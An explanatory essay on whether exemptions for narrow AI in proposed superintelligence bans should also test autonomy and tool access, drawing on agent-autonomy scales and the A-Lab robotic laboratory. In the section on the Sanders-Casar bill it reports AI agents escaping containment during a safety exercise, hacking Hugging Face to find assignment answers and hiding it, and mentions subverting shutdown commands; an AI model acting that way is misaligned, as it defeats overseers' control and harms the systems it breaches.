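# Autonomy and Tool Access in Exemptions for Narrow AI

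## What does a ban on superintelligence exempt, and by what test?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would be much smarter than people at every cognitive task. A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that would forbid building it, either permanently or until developers know how to keep it under control. A research group published a complete draft treaty for such a ban in November 2025, and two members of the US Congress introduced a bill for one in September 2026. Most people who propose these bans would exempt narrow AI, meaning systems confined to one domain such as driving, medicine or materials science.

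The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on how AI models are made. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that produce a model's behaviour. Engineers don't write that behaviour by hand, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model will pursue or how it will act in a new situation. A system that surpassed people at everything and had aims its makers did not intend could permanently remove humanity from power. MIRI says many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and argues that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers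 who publish at the main AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before the dangerous system exists, and nobody knows how large a training run would produce one. Drafters therefore set the threshold well below the level they fear, so the ban also covers a lot of AI that worries nobody. An exemption, or carve-out, is a clause that permits a class of systems or activities the ban would otherwise cover. Narrow AI is the obvious candidate. A model that reads chest scans cannot take over an AI laboratory's research, and improving it does little to advance general intelligence. It may also save lives, and a ban that stopped it would be harder to defend politically.

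This reasoning is sound about competence, but the harm the drafters fear also involves action. Scher and colleagues place the gravest risk in systems that "don't remain passive tools". Senator Bernie Sanders, the lead sponsor of the American bill, told the Associated Press that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). An exemption might test either what a system knows or what it can do unsupervised.

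### Narrowness, autonomy, agency and tool access

An AI system is narrow if it is competent in only one domain or a few related tasks. A phone app that identifies birds by their song is narrow because it cannot help with unrelated work like tax returns. The opposite is a general system, such as a chatbot that can draft a will, fix a computer program and plan a holiday.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts on schedule, steers around the furniture and returns to its charger while its owner is at work has a good deal of autonomy, while an upright vacuum cleaner, which a person has to push, has none. Engineers in several fields have built scales to measure autonomy.

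Agency is the range of actions a system can take. A tower crane can swing a ten-tonne beam across a building site, but an operator controls every movement, so the crane has more agency than the robot vacuum cleaner and less autonomy. Many writers on AI use the two words interchangeably, or reserve "agency" for the pursuit of goals. Distinguishing them lets a regulator ask separately what a machine can do and whether a person has to approve it first.

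Tool access means the connections through which a model's output has effects. A language model by itself only produces text, but if a user links it to an online bank account, that text can pay bills or empty the account. Other tools include code execution, laboratory instruments, robots and other AI agents. A system's agency depends largely on which tools it can use.

A model's narrowness depends mostly on its training, which determines what it is competent at. An operator can add a tool in an afternoon without changing the model's parameters, and can remove the human approval step just as quickly. An exemption based on narrowness may therefore miss changes in tool access and autonomy. The draft treaty is the most detailed text available, so it is the best place to check whether an exemption has this gap.

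### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and research into better AI methods. They measure scale by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In their draft, monitoring begins at one threshold and prohibition at a higher one. A separate limit applies to post-training, the further training that adapts an existing model, for instance to follow instructions.

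| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval and no monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Prior approval, then monitoring by coalition authorities |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibition |
| Post-training above 10^23 operations | Prohibition |

These limits are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, took about 5 × 10^24. Under the draft, nobody could train either model again. People could keep using them, since the draft's stated purpose is to halt the advance of capabilities while preserving access to existing AI.

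Below the lower threshold, the draft does not test a model's subject matter or autonomy, so a developer needs no exemption. The draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is a widely used AI processor, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) If each chip performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, half its peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic, sixteen perform 1.6 × 10^16 and would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A small firm could therefore train a specialised model in a few days on unmonitored equipment.

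The draft treaty restricts research on AI algorithms as well as the size of training runs, because a limit on size alone would become ineffective within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22, the threshold below which nobody monitors, in a little more than four years. A single invention can speed this up further, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the requirement by a factor of about 7.

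Article IV of this scheme, on training, allows exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Article VIII, on research, still permits application-specific work. Scher and colleagues say the aim is to prevent more capable general models while still allowing "safe and beneficial narrow AI models", and they want the coalition to encourage work on these narrow models.

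Under both articles, a developer qualifies for an exemption by showing what the model will be used for. The exemption permits the developer to train the model or carry out research on it. The draft sets no conditions on how much the finished system may do without a person, or on which instruments, accounts and other programs it may control.

The test has little to do with autonomy, as self-driving vehicles show. A driverless taxi chooses its lane, its speed and when to brake many times a minute, with nobody at the wheel. It is among the most autonomous machines the public encounters, yet self-driving vehicles are a named example of what the draft would exempt. That choice is reasonable, because the car can take only a few actions (steering, braking, accelerating, signalling), and traffic law and vehicle licensing govern how it drives. Medical devices have their own regulators too. The draft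 can leave the conduct of both systems to other bodies of law because that law already exists. It is less clear what law would do the same for a materials laboratory, where the rules on chemicals and equipment are mostly written for a chemist who decides what to mix.

Suppose a company trains a model to propose new battery materials, using 10^23 operations. It applies for approval, states the model's intended use and submits to monitoring during the run. Inspectors check that it has used only approved training methods, as the draft requires for runs of this size, and the model passes. A month later, the company connects the model to a robotic synthesis line and a furnace, lets it read the measurements and choose the next experiment, and leaves it running overnight without staff. The training rules don't require another inspection because there has been no new training run. The exemption still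 applies because the model still works on battery materials. The danger depends on what the line can make and what stops it, but the draft doesn't require anyone to check either.

Scher and colleagues leave use unrestricted because they think the danger comes from more capable general models. If nobody trains such models, they argue, people can use the existing ones as they like. Controls on inference (running a trained model) would be more invasive than controls on training, because they would affect the daily business of everyone who uses AI. Leaving them out considerably reduces the burden of enforcing a treaty that must already track chips across the world and interview researchers.

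In 2025, Scher and colleagues accepted that governments will have to control inference as well as training once someone has trained a system that can cause catastrophic harm when it runs, or one that can substantially automate AI development. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The libertarian magazine Reason reported the estimate in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Speeding up research is some way short of automating it, but the estimate weakens the assumption that use can safely go unregulated as long as training stops. It matters mainly for general models, and only indirectly for narrow systems, because an exempt system may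 well contain a general model that plans and calls the tools.

The draft is less clear about tools than about training. Article II's definition of frontier methods excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Connecting a finished model to a code interpreter or a robot arm changes no parameters either, so on this reading it falls outside the restrictions. But in the notes to Article VIII, Scher and colleagues count advances in inference as algorithmic progress, which the research restrictions exist to stop. Much of what makes a model more useful with tools comes from such advances, including better ways of splitting up a task, checking intermediate results or passing work between several copies of a model.

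Two cases seem reasonably clear. A hospital that links an approved diagnostic model to its appointment system is using an ordinary product and would hardly count as a research group. A developer who trains a model further so that it uses tools well is changing its parameters, so the limit on post-training applies. The case of an engineer who leaves the model unchanged but writes a new program around it that makes it far more capable is less clear. Under the definitions this work seems to be unrestricted, but under the notes it may be restricted research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a form of this problem when they list, as a weakness of their plan, that capability may come to depend less on training and more on computation at the time of use, as it began to do with OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models.

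No government has taken up the draft, and its drafters say the political will for it does not exist. They propose it as an end point to be reached in stages. The draft is useful on the question of exemptions because it had to specify what open letters can leave vague, and it uses application as the test.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill takes another approach. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the bill aimed to stop companies "from building machines humans cannot control". It also referred to an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban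 on superintelligent AI* (2026) that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, while trying to hide what they were doing. Anthropic and Meta later said their systems had committed similar hacks, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders calls for global ban on AI superintelligence*. All these cases involved agents acting through tools, but the bill does not define its target by tool use.

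A system falls under the ban if it meets either part of the definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second part covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The introduced text is worded a little differently. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, its first part covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and its second part adds the destruction of humanity.

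The sponsors pair this permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI, which they define as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, ten times the upper threshold in the MIRI draft. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

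Sanders and Casar name no exemption for narrow AI in their summary, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports none in its account of the bill as introduced, though the bill may contain one. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. The bill's definition itself spares narrow AI. A model that outperforms every radiologist at reading scans, but can do nothing else, does not match people across a broad range of domains. If it also took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, the pause would not apply to it. This exempts narrow AI by omission, which is more practical than the MIRI approach because nobody has to keep a list of approved applications.

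The omission is not complete, however, because the bill would also ban a third category, any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six, and Reason reports that any one is enough. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. None of these traits, as reported, depends on breadth. A model that only designs proteins could plausibly help with a biological weapon. A model that only tunes the training of other models is as narrow as a chess program, but it is designed to accelerate AI research. The American ban might cover both models, even though their work would be application-specific in the ordinary sense.

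Reason's main objection is that the list covers too much. The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories already run. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, whether for customers or inside the company, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. Supporters could answer that a bill written to stop the leading laboratories should cover what they build, but this is a weaker defence of applying it to the maker of a specialised research tool, who might possess a banned system without wanting to build a superintelligence.

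The sponsors' summary says almost nothing about autonomy. It sets no limit on how long a system may run without a person or on which decisions a person must approve. It does address control in its list of dangerous capabilities that the new agency would have companies remove, which includes "subverting shutdown commands" and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Subverting a shutdown command concerns how a system responds when somebody tries to stop it, so a laboratory model that runs unattended all weekend has no such capability to remove if it would obey the command at once.

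The bill could be read to take account of a system's tools in two ways. The first limb, in the sponsors' wording, covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach human performance, and adding tools is about the easiest modification. The second limb requires that a system be able to carry out a plan as well as form one, which depends on what the system is connected to. A court might therefore find that the same model is lawful on an isolated computer and unlawful with a network connection and a large budget. Neither reading would help much with narrow systems, because both depend on whether the tools make a system very dangerous, and a battery laboratory running unattended would probably stay far below that level.

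The bill, S. 5493, has not advanced since it was introduced. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but did not endorse the bill and called for a more measured approach. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has spoken of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that builds better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing text.

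An older Senate bill shows that legislators can include autonomy in a definition of superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would not itself ban anything, but it would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's page on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would have to assess systems that can run for long stretches without human involvement, can think at least as well as people in most fields, and may be able to alter themselves to get round human control. Autonomy is listed first, but it is only one of several marks of superintelligence, and general competence is another. A system that runs for weeks by itself but is competent only in battery chemistry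 would therefore meet the autonomy criterion without meeting the one for general competence.

Hawley's wording at least separates the two properties, unlike the exemptions for narrow AI. An official applying the MIRI draft to the battery company would check what its model is about and how many operations went into it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the official would check how capable the model is and whether it has any of six traits. Neither test requires the official to check whether anyone is present when the furnace comes on. The remaining question is whether a test of subject matter also determines what a system may do unattended.

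## Can a system be narrow and autonomous at the same time?

Narrow systems that work unsupervised are already common. A robotic lawn mower cuts the grass while its owner is out but can do nothing else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for AI safety research, uses the mower to distinguish autonomy from generality and from "domain intelligence", meaning skill at a particular kind of task. The mower has only autonomy. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, is highly skilled in its domain but neither general nor autonomous. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be skilled and autonomous but still narrow.

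The subject a system works on therefore doesn't show whether anyone supervises it. The same document also gives the best argument for not pursuing the question further, which is that the risk of losing control of the car would be negligible because its generality is low. Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. A driverless car won't cause that, but it can run somebody over, and an unattended laboratory can make something toxic.

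### Four properties of an AI agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted their autonomy scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for driving automation. The "principal" in their scale is whoever directs the system, usually a person or group.

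| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can't perform any task |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
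| 3 | Performs most tasks; the principal has a say in critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across several different domains |
| 4 | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works across most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Performs all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Performs every human cognitive task |

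Efficacy is a system's power to change its surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from the size of the changes a system can make and the kind of environment it makes them in. In a simulated environment, such as a computer game, an operator can often undo what the system does. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly, and some of the results are irreversible.

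| Impact on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Minor (local and temporary changes) | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate (substantial and lasting changes) | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive (close to full control) | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A medical AI that suggests diagnoses to a doctor works in a mediated environment. If a hospital lets the same AI give treatment through connected devices, it works in a physical environment and moves one column to the right in the matrix, although its medical knowledge is the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard the matrix as a rough guide and say that each sector needs its own analysis. They use "agency" for all four properties together. If agency instead means the range of actions a system can take, efficacy is the closest of the four, but it also reflects how much those actions matter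 in the system's environment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used the scales to profile four real systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, gets A.3 for autonomy because it chooses its own moves, but people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. Its efficacy is E.1 because it can affect only the outcome of a simulated game. It pursues one goal, winning, through a complex sequence of moves (GC.2) and can only play Go (G.1).

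A Waymo driverless car scores A.4 for autonomy. It drives without human control, though staff monitor it remotely and it may ask for help in unusual situations. It scores E.4 because it acts directly on the physical world and nobody can undo a collision. It scores GC.4 because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic law. Its generality is only G.2 because it handles only the related tasks that make up driving.

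The other two systems are chatbots, and both score G.3 for generality. For autonomy, ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, scores A.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a computer, scores A.3. The car is therefore the most autonomous of the four and narrower than either chatbot. Four hand-picked systems can't establish a general pattern, and the car's score is relative to its job, since "all tasks" means all the tasks of driving.

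### Choosing autonomy and agency separately

A developer can set a system's autonomy separately from its tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can call a calculator but cannot browse the web. Its agency is low because it has only one tool, but its autonomy is high if it runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of calculations that nobody checks. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Feng and colleagues separate the two properties because they give regulators different ways to intervene. A regulator worried about the calculator agent could require someone to check its work, and one worried about the other agent could take away some of its tools.

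They divide autonomy into five levels according to the role left to the user. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, they keep one agent's model, tools and computer fixed and ask it each time to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the two divide up the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who can pause the agent and request changes but no longer does any of the research. The agent asks the consultant which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable.

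At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent returns to the user only when it can't get past an obstacle, such as a missing password, or when it needs a signature for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer and can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control. The agent could do the same work at every level, since the developer changes only the points at which it must stop and the control the user has.

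Neighbouring autonomy levels can differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user's approval to do so. If the approval is a simple click, they argue, the two carry similar risks. They also worry that approvers will lose interest and agree to everything. A high level therefore indicates that supervision is missing more reliably than a low level indicates that it works.

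*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) puts both properties on one scale, on which an agent rises as its user provides less input and its developer writes less of the code. That is enough to support the paper's warning that people give up control as agents become more autonomous. A single scale is less useful for writing an exemption, because the calculator agent would belong near the bottom for its tools and near the top for its lack of supervision.

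Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, make autonomy and agency the two axes of a design chart for regulated organisations such as public authorities. They take their autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues and add five levels of agency. At the first level, a model only reasons about the text it receives. At the second, it can also use local tools that cannot reach other systems, and at the third, it can read outside sources. The fourth level covers changes to outside systems that are easy to undo, such as a draft, and the fifth covers changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, so a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

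Safin and Balta give examples of all four combinations of high and low autonomy and agency. A program that summarises text for a clerk, who then copies the summary elsewhere, is low in both. A tool that updates official records has high agency, but its autonomy is low if an operator triggers every step. A monitor that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal page has high autonomy but low agency, and they consider it viable even under strict rules because it can't alter any official record. An agent that files contracts from start to finish without a human signature is high in both, and they consider it the hardest to deploy.

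*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced AI, scores a system separately on its capability, its autonomy and the consequences of errors in its domain. A system with authority to act externally for extended periods moves towards a higher tier even if its capability alone would put it lower. A system specialised for a high-consequence domain, such as biological design or aviation, also moves up, and the proposal would place it above a general-purpose system of equal capability. An exemption for narrow AI instead treats specialisation as a reason for lighter rules.

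### One enzyme model in four settings

Suppose a company has trained a model to design enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The company wants an enzyme that breaks down the polyester in old clothes. The model can propose new proteins, predict how stable they will be and run the field's standard simulation software, but it is useless for anything outside protein design. This places it at G.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, mastery of closely related tasks.

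At first the company puts the model behind a web form. A chemist types in the reaction, the model returns twenty designs, and the chemist decides which, if any, to make. The model automates one task (A.1) and pursues one goal directly (GC.1). Its output has only a minor effect and reaches the laboratory through a person, so its efficacy is E.2.

The company then lets the model run code on its servers. The model designs a batch, simulates each protein, discards the failures and tries again, saving its results in the project's shared files. A chemist follows the work, can take over at any time and still chooses what to make. The system now rates A.2 and GC.2. Efficacy rises to E.3 because the model can take many more actions and make lasting changes to the company's files. If the company confined the code to a sealed computer that it could reset, the environment would count as simulated and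 efficacy would stay at E.2.

Next the company connects the model to robots, as some real laboratories do. The robots assemble the DNA for each design, insert it into bacteria, grow the cultures and measure how fast the resulting enzyme digests polyester. The model uses the measurements to design the next round, in a closed loop with no person between the result and the next action. A technician gets a call only if a reading falls outside set limits. Within those limits, the system performs every task (A.4). It also balances subgoals such as speed, stability and yield (GC.3) and makes lasting changes in a physical environment (E.4). If the robots handled only tiny samples in sealed plates, the impact would be minor and efficacy would be E.3.

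Finally, the company opens the original web form to other programs. A customer has a general AI agent that searches the literature, writes code, answers email and orders supplies. The agent sends the enzyme model a reaction, gets twenty designs back and continues its project, while the customer makes the critical decisions. It makes sense to score the assembled system here. Its profile roughly matches the one Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools: A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3. Sonnet is a 2024 model, and an agent built on a leading 2026 model would arguably reach G.4.

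| Setting | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form read by a chemist | A.1 | E.2 | GC.1 | G.2 |
| Code execution on company servers | A.2 | E.3 | GC.2 | G.2 |
| Closed loop with laboratory robots | A.4 | E.4 | GC.3 | G.2 |
| General agent that calls the model | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 or higher |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not score an enzyme model themselves, and another reader of their definitions might move some of these entries by a level, but the overall pattern would remain. Between the web form and the robots, autonomy rises by three levels and efficacy by two, while generality stays the same. The company never retrained the model, and a test based on subject matter would exempt all three arrangements, as well as the battery laboratory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect such shifts because a system's profile changes with its tools and how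 people deploy it, and they recommend reassessing each deployment regularly.

When the general agent uses the enzyme model, the model is still narrow, but the agent can also write software and negotiate with suppliers. If "system" in an exemption means the model, the arrangement qualifies. If it means everything that works together on the customer's project, the arrangement is as general as the agent in charge, and the exemption shouldn't apply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when an agent has changed so much that it counts as a different agent, and they leave the question open. The drafter of an exemption has to answer it, because the answer decides which system the certificate covers.

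The general agent also complicates the idea of a user. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. In their example, a chatbot that consults a specialised medical agent is that agent's user. By this definition, the general agent is the enzyme model's operator and is in full charge of it, which puts the model at the lowest level of autonomy even if no human ever looks at its designs. A rule that a "user" must approve each design would therefore let the general agent give that approval.

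Naming a human in the rule avoids this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes a four-level scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that defines each level by the human's role. At the first level, only a human decides whether to act on the system's recommendations. At the second, the system proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it. At the third, the system acts unless a human steps in, and at the fourth it acts without any human involvement. The web form belongs at the first level. The robot loop belongs at the third while a technician is watching and at the fourth when no one is there, so its level depends on staffing as well as software.

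### Does autonomy require general competence?

A narrow system can be allowed to run unattended without being able to do so well. Outside a controlled setting, a system that runs for weeks will meet problems nobody planned for, such as a supplier who sends the wrong chemical or an inspector who wants to see the records. Dealing with them takes broad competence. A critic could argue that truly autonomous systems will therefore be general, and that a separate test of autonomy would add little because a ban on superintelligence already restricts general systems.

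There is some support for the idea that a system can be both narrow and autonomous. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a sceptical study of how people talk about AI, notes that definitions of autonomy exist mainly for heavily standardised environments such as factories, air travel and railways, where people fix the goals and rules in advance. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) scores autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 1. Fixed automation scores at least 0.95 for autonomy on scripted work, but it fails as soon as conditions drift slightly from the script. For more advanced AI, though, the scale's minimum scores rise together, from 0.6 to 1 for autonomy and from 0.3 to 1 for generality. Its designers chose those minimums, so they reflect expectations about how AI will develop rather than a measured correlation.

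Safin and Balta also think that designers cannot set autonomy and agency freely in practice. More autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct mistakes, so a system stays reliable only if it is limited to actions its model can handle alone. A stronger model widens that range. They don't measure this relationship, but one of their examples helps show what kind of competence matters. A public body built a system to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. In one version, an expert had to approve every email. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers sent only the low-confidence cases to an expert. The system gained autonomy because it became more reliable at sorting documents, without gaining any other skill.

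The objection also confuses how much freedom a system has with how well it uses that freedom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, distinguishes the two, noting that a system may receive broad permissions while performing poorly on long tasks. Poor performance is no protection if the system controls something hazardous. For example, an enzyme model that can't recognise a contaminated culture will keep growing it overnight, when nobody is there to notice.

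How much freedom people give a system depends partly on their own habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works before it stops. In the longest sessions, that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. Claude is a general model, so the result doesn't directly concern narrow systems, but it does show that a regulator cannot infer from a model's capability how long a system runs unsupervised.

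Autonomy and generality are probably correlated. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that the most advanced AI systems have gained in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a system that can handle more unexpected situations is better suited to running unsupervised. Whether this correlation matters for an exemption depends on what "independent" means. Two properties are logically independent if any level of one can occur with any level of the other without contradiction. They are independent in practice if knowing one gives no information about the other.

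Autonomy and generality are logically independent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causal responsibility to AI, varies an AI's autonomy in its scenarios while keeping efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same. An experimenter can describe any combination of these properties on paper, but some combinations would not work if engineers tried to build them.

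An exemption that tests only a system's domain works only if almost all narrow systems are supervised, because an official certifies one system at a time and can't infer much about it from a general tendency. A separate test of autonomy is therefore worth having even if most narrow systems are closely supervised. Lifts have a weight limit for a similar reason. The number of people inside is closely correlated with the load on the cable, but two people might bring in a piano. A separate test requires narrowness and autonomy to be logically independent, though they can still be correlated in practice. It also requires some evidence that people can build systems that are both narrow and highly autonomous, since a rule against something nobody can make would be pointless. Waymo's cars provide that evidence.

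The objection is weakest where narrow AI is most useful. A robotic laboratory uses the same plates, chemicals and procedures every day, so its engineers have already removed most of the surprises that would call for broad competence. Factories and warehouses are similar. The objection is sound in less orderly settings, where an enzyme model would soon get stuck. But a company that wants help with suppliers, staff and paperwork can put a general agent in charge instead of broadening its enzyme model, and the model's exemption would still describe a system limited to proteins.

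## How does a narrow model come to act once it is connected to tools?

Suppose a narrow model predicts that two powders will form a useful compound at 900°C. The prediction has a physical effect only if a chemist decides to try it or a program passes the temperature to a furnace.

A self-driving laboratory is one in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes its work as a repeating cycle, which for the furnace would run roughly as follows:

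1. The model uses the results so far to predict which experiment is worth trying next.
2. An orchestrator turns that prediction into instructions for the machines. An orchestrator is the program or model that decides which tool or model to call next and passes results between them.
3. Robots weigh out the powders and the furnace heats them.
4. An instrument measures the product, and software interprets the measurement.
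5. The orchestrator returns the interpretation to the model, which predicts again.

A thermostat also works in a closed loop, but it can only turn a boiler on or off. A self-driving laboratory may have thousands of possible next steps, including some that nobody has tried. Its mistakes are also more serious than a chatbot's false statements, because a wrong command can break equipment, use up scarce materials or put people at risk.

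### The A-Lab in 2023

The A-Lab at Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders like those used in batteries and ceramics. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports on 17 days of its continuous operation. The researchers gave the laboratory 57 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. They had already excluded radioactive, very rare and toxic elements, as well as compounds that would react with air.

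Several specialised models then handled different steps. One compared each target with 33,343 recipes extracted from the scientific literature and proposed up to five sets of ingredients, based on the most similar known materials. Another predicted the furnace temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol, dried them, heated them for four hours and ground up the product. A machine then measured how the powder scattered X-rays, which produces a pattern characteristic of its crystals. Two more models used this pattern to estimate how much of the powder was the target.

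If the target made up more than half of the product, the laboratory moved on. Otherwise an algorithm called ARROWS3 proposed another recipe. It kept a record of which pairs of substances had reacted and what they had formed, so it could avoid routes that would not produce the target. The cycle continued until a recipe succeeded or the recipes ran out.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 compounds. Thirty of these came from recipes based on the literature. The other six were harder cases that needed the closed loop, in which an algorithm learned from the laboratory's own failures. Most of the successes therefore came from automation and a good first guess.

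People loaded the powders and containers, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with faults, which occurred at an average rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half. They also analysed a sample by hand when the software could not fit its X-ray pattern well, but they did not have to approve each recipe.

Szymanski and colleagues describe the laboratory's autonomy as emerging from the sum of its automated parts. This is a problem for an inspector who certifies models one at a time, because the inspector would find a recipe recommender, a temperature predictor and a pattern reader, none of which acts on its own.

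### The dispute over the A-Lab's results

The paper, first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, originally claimed 41 successes out of 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed the novelty of the materials and the automated reading of the X-ray patterns. They concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions had assigned each metal its own place in the crystal, while in the known versions different metals share places at random.

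In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant the materials were new to the platform, not necessarily new to science, and they changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the title. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes out of 57. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the successes and judged four inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%.

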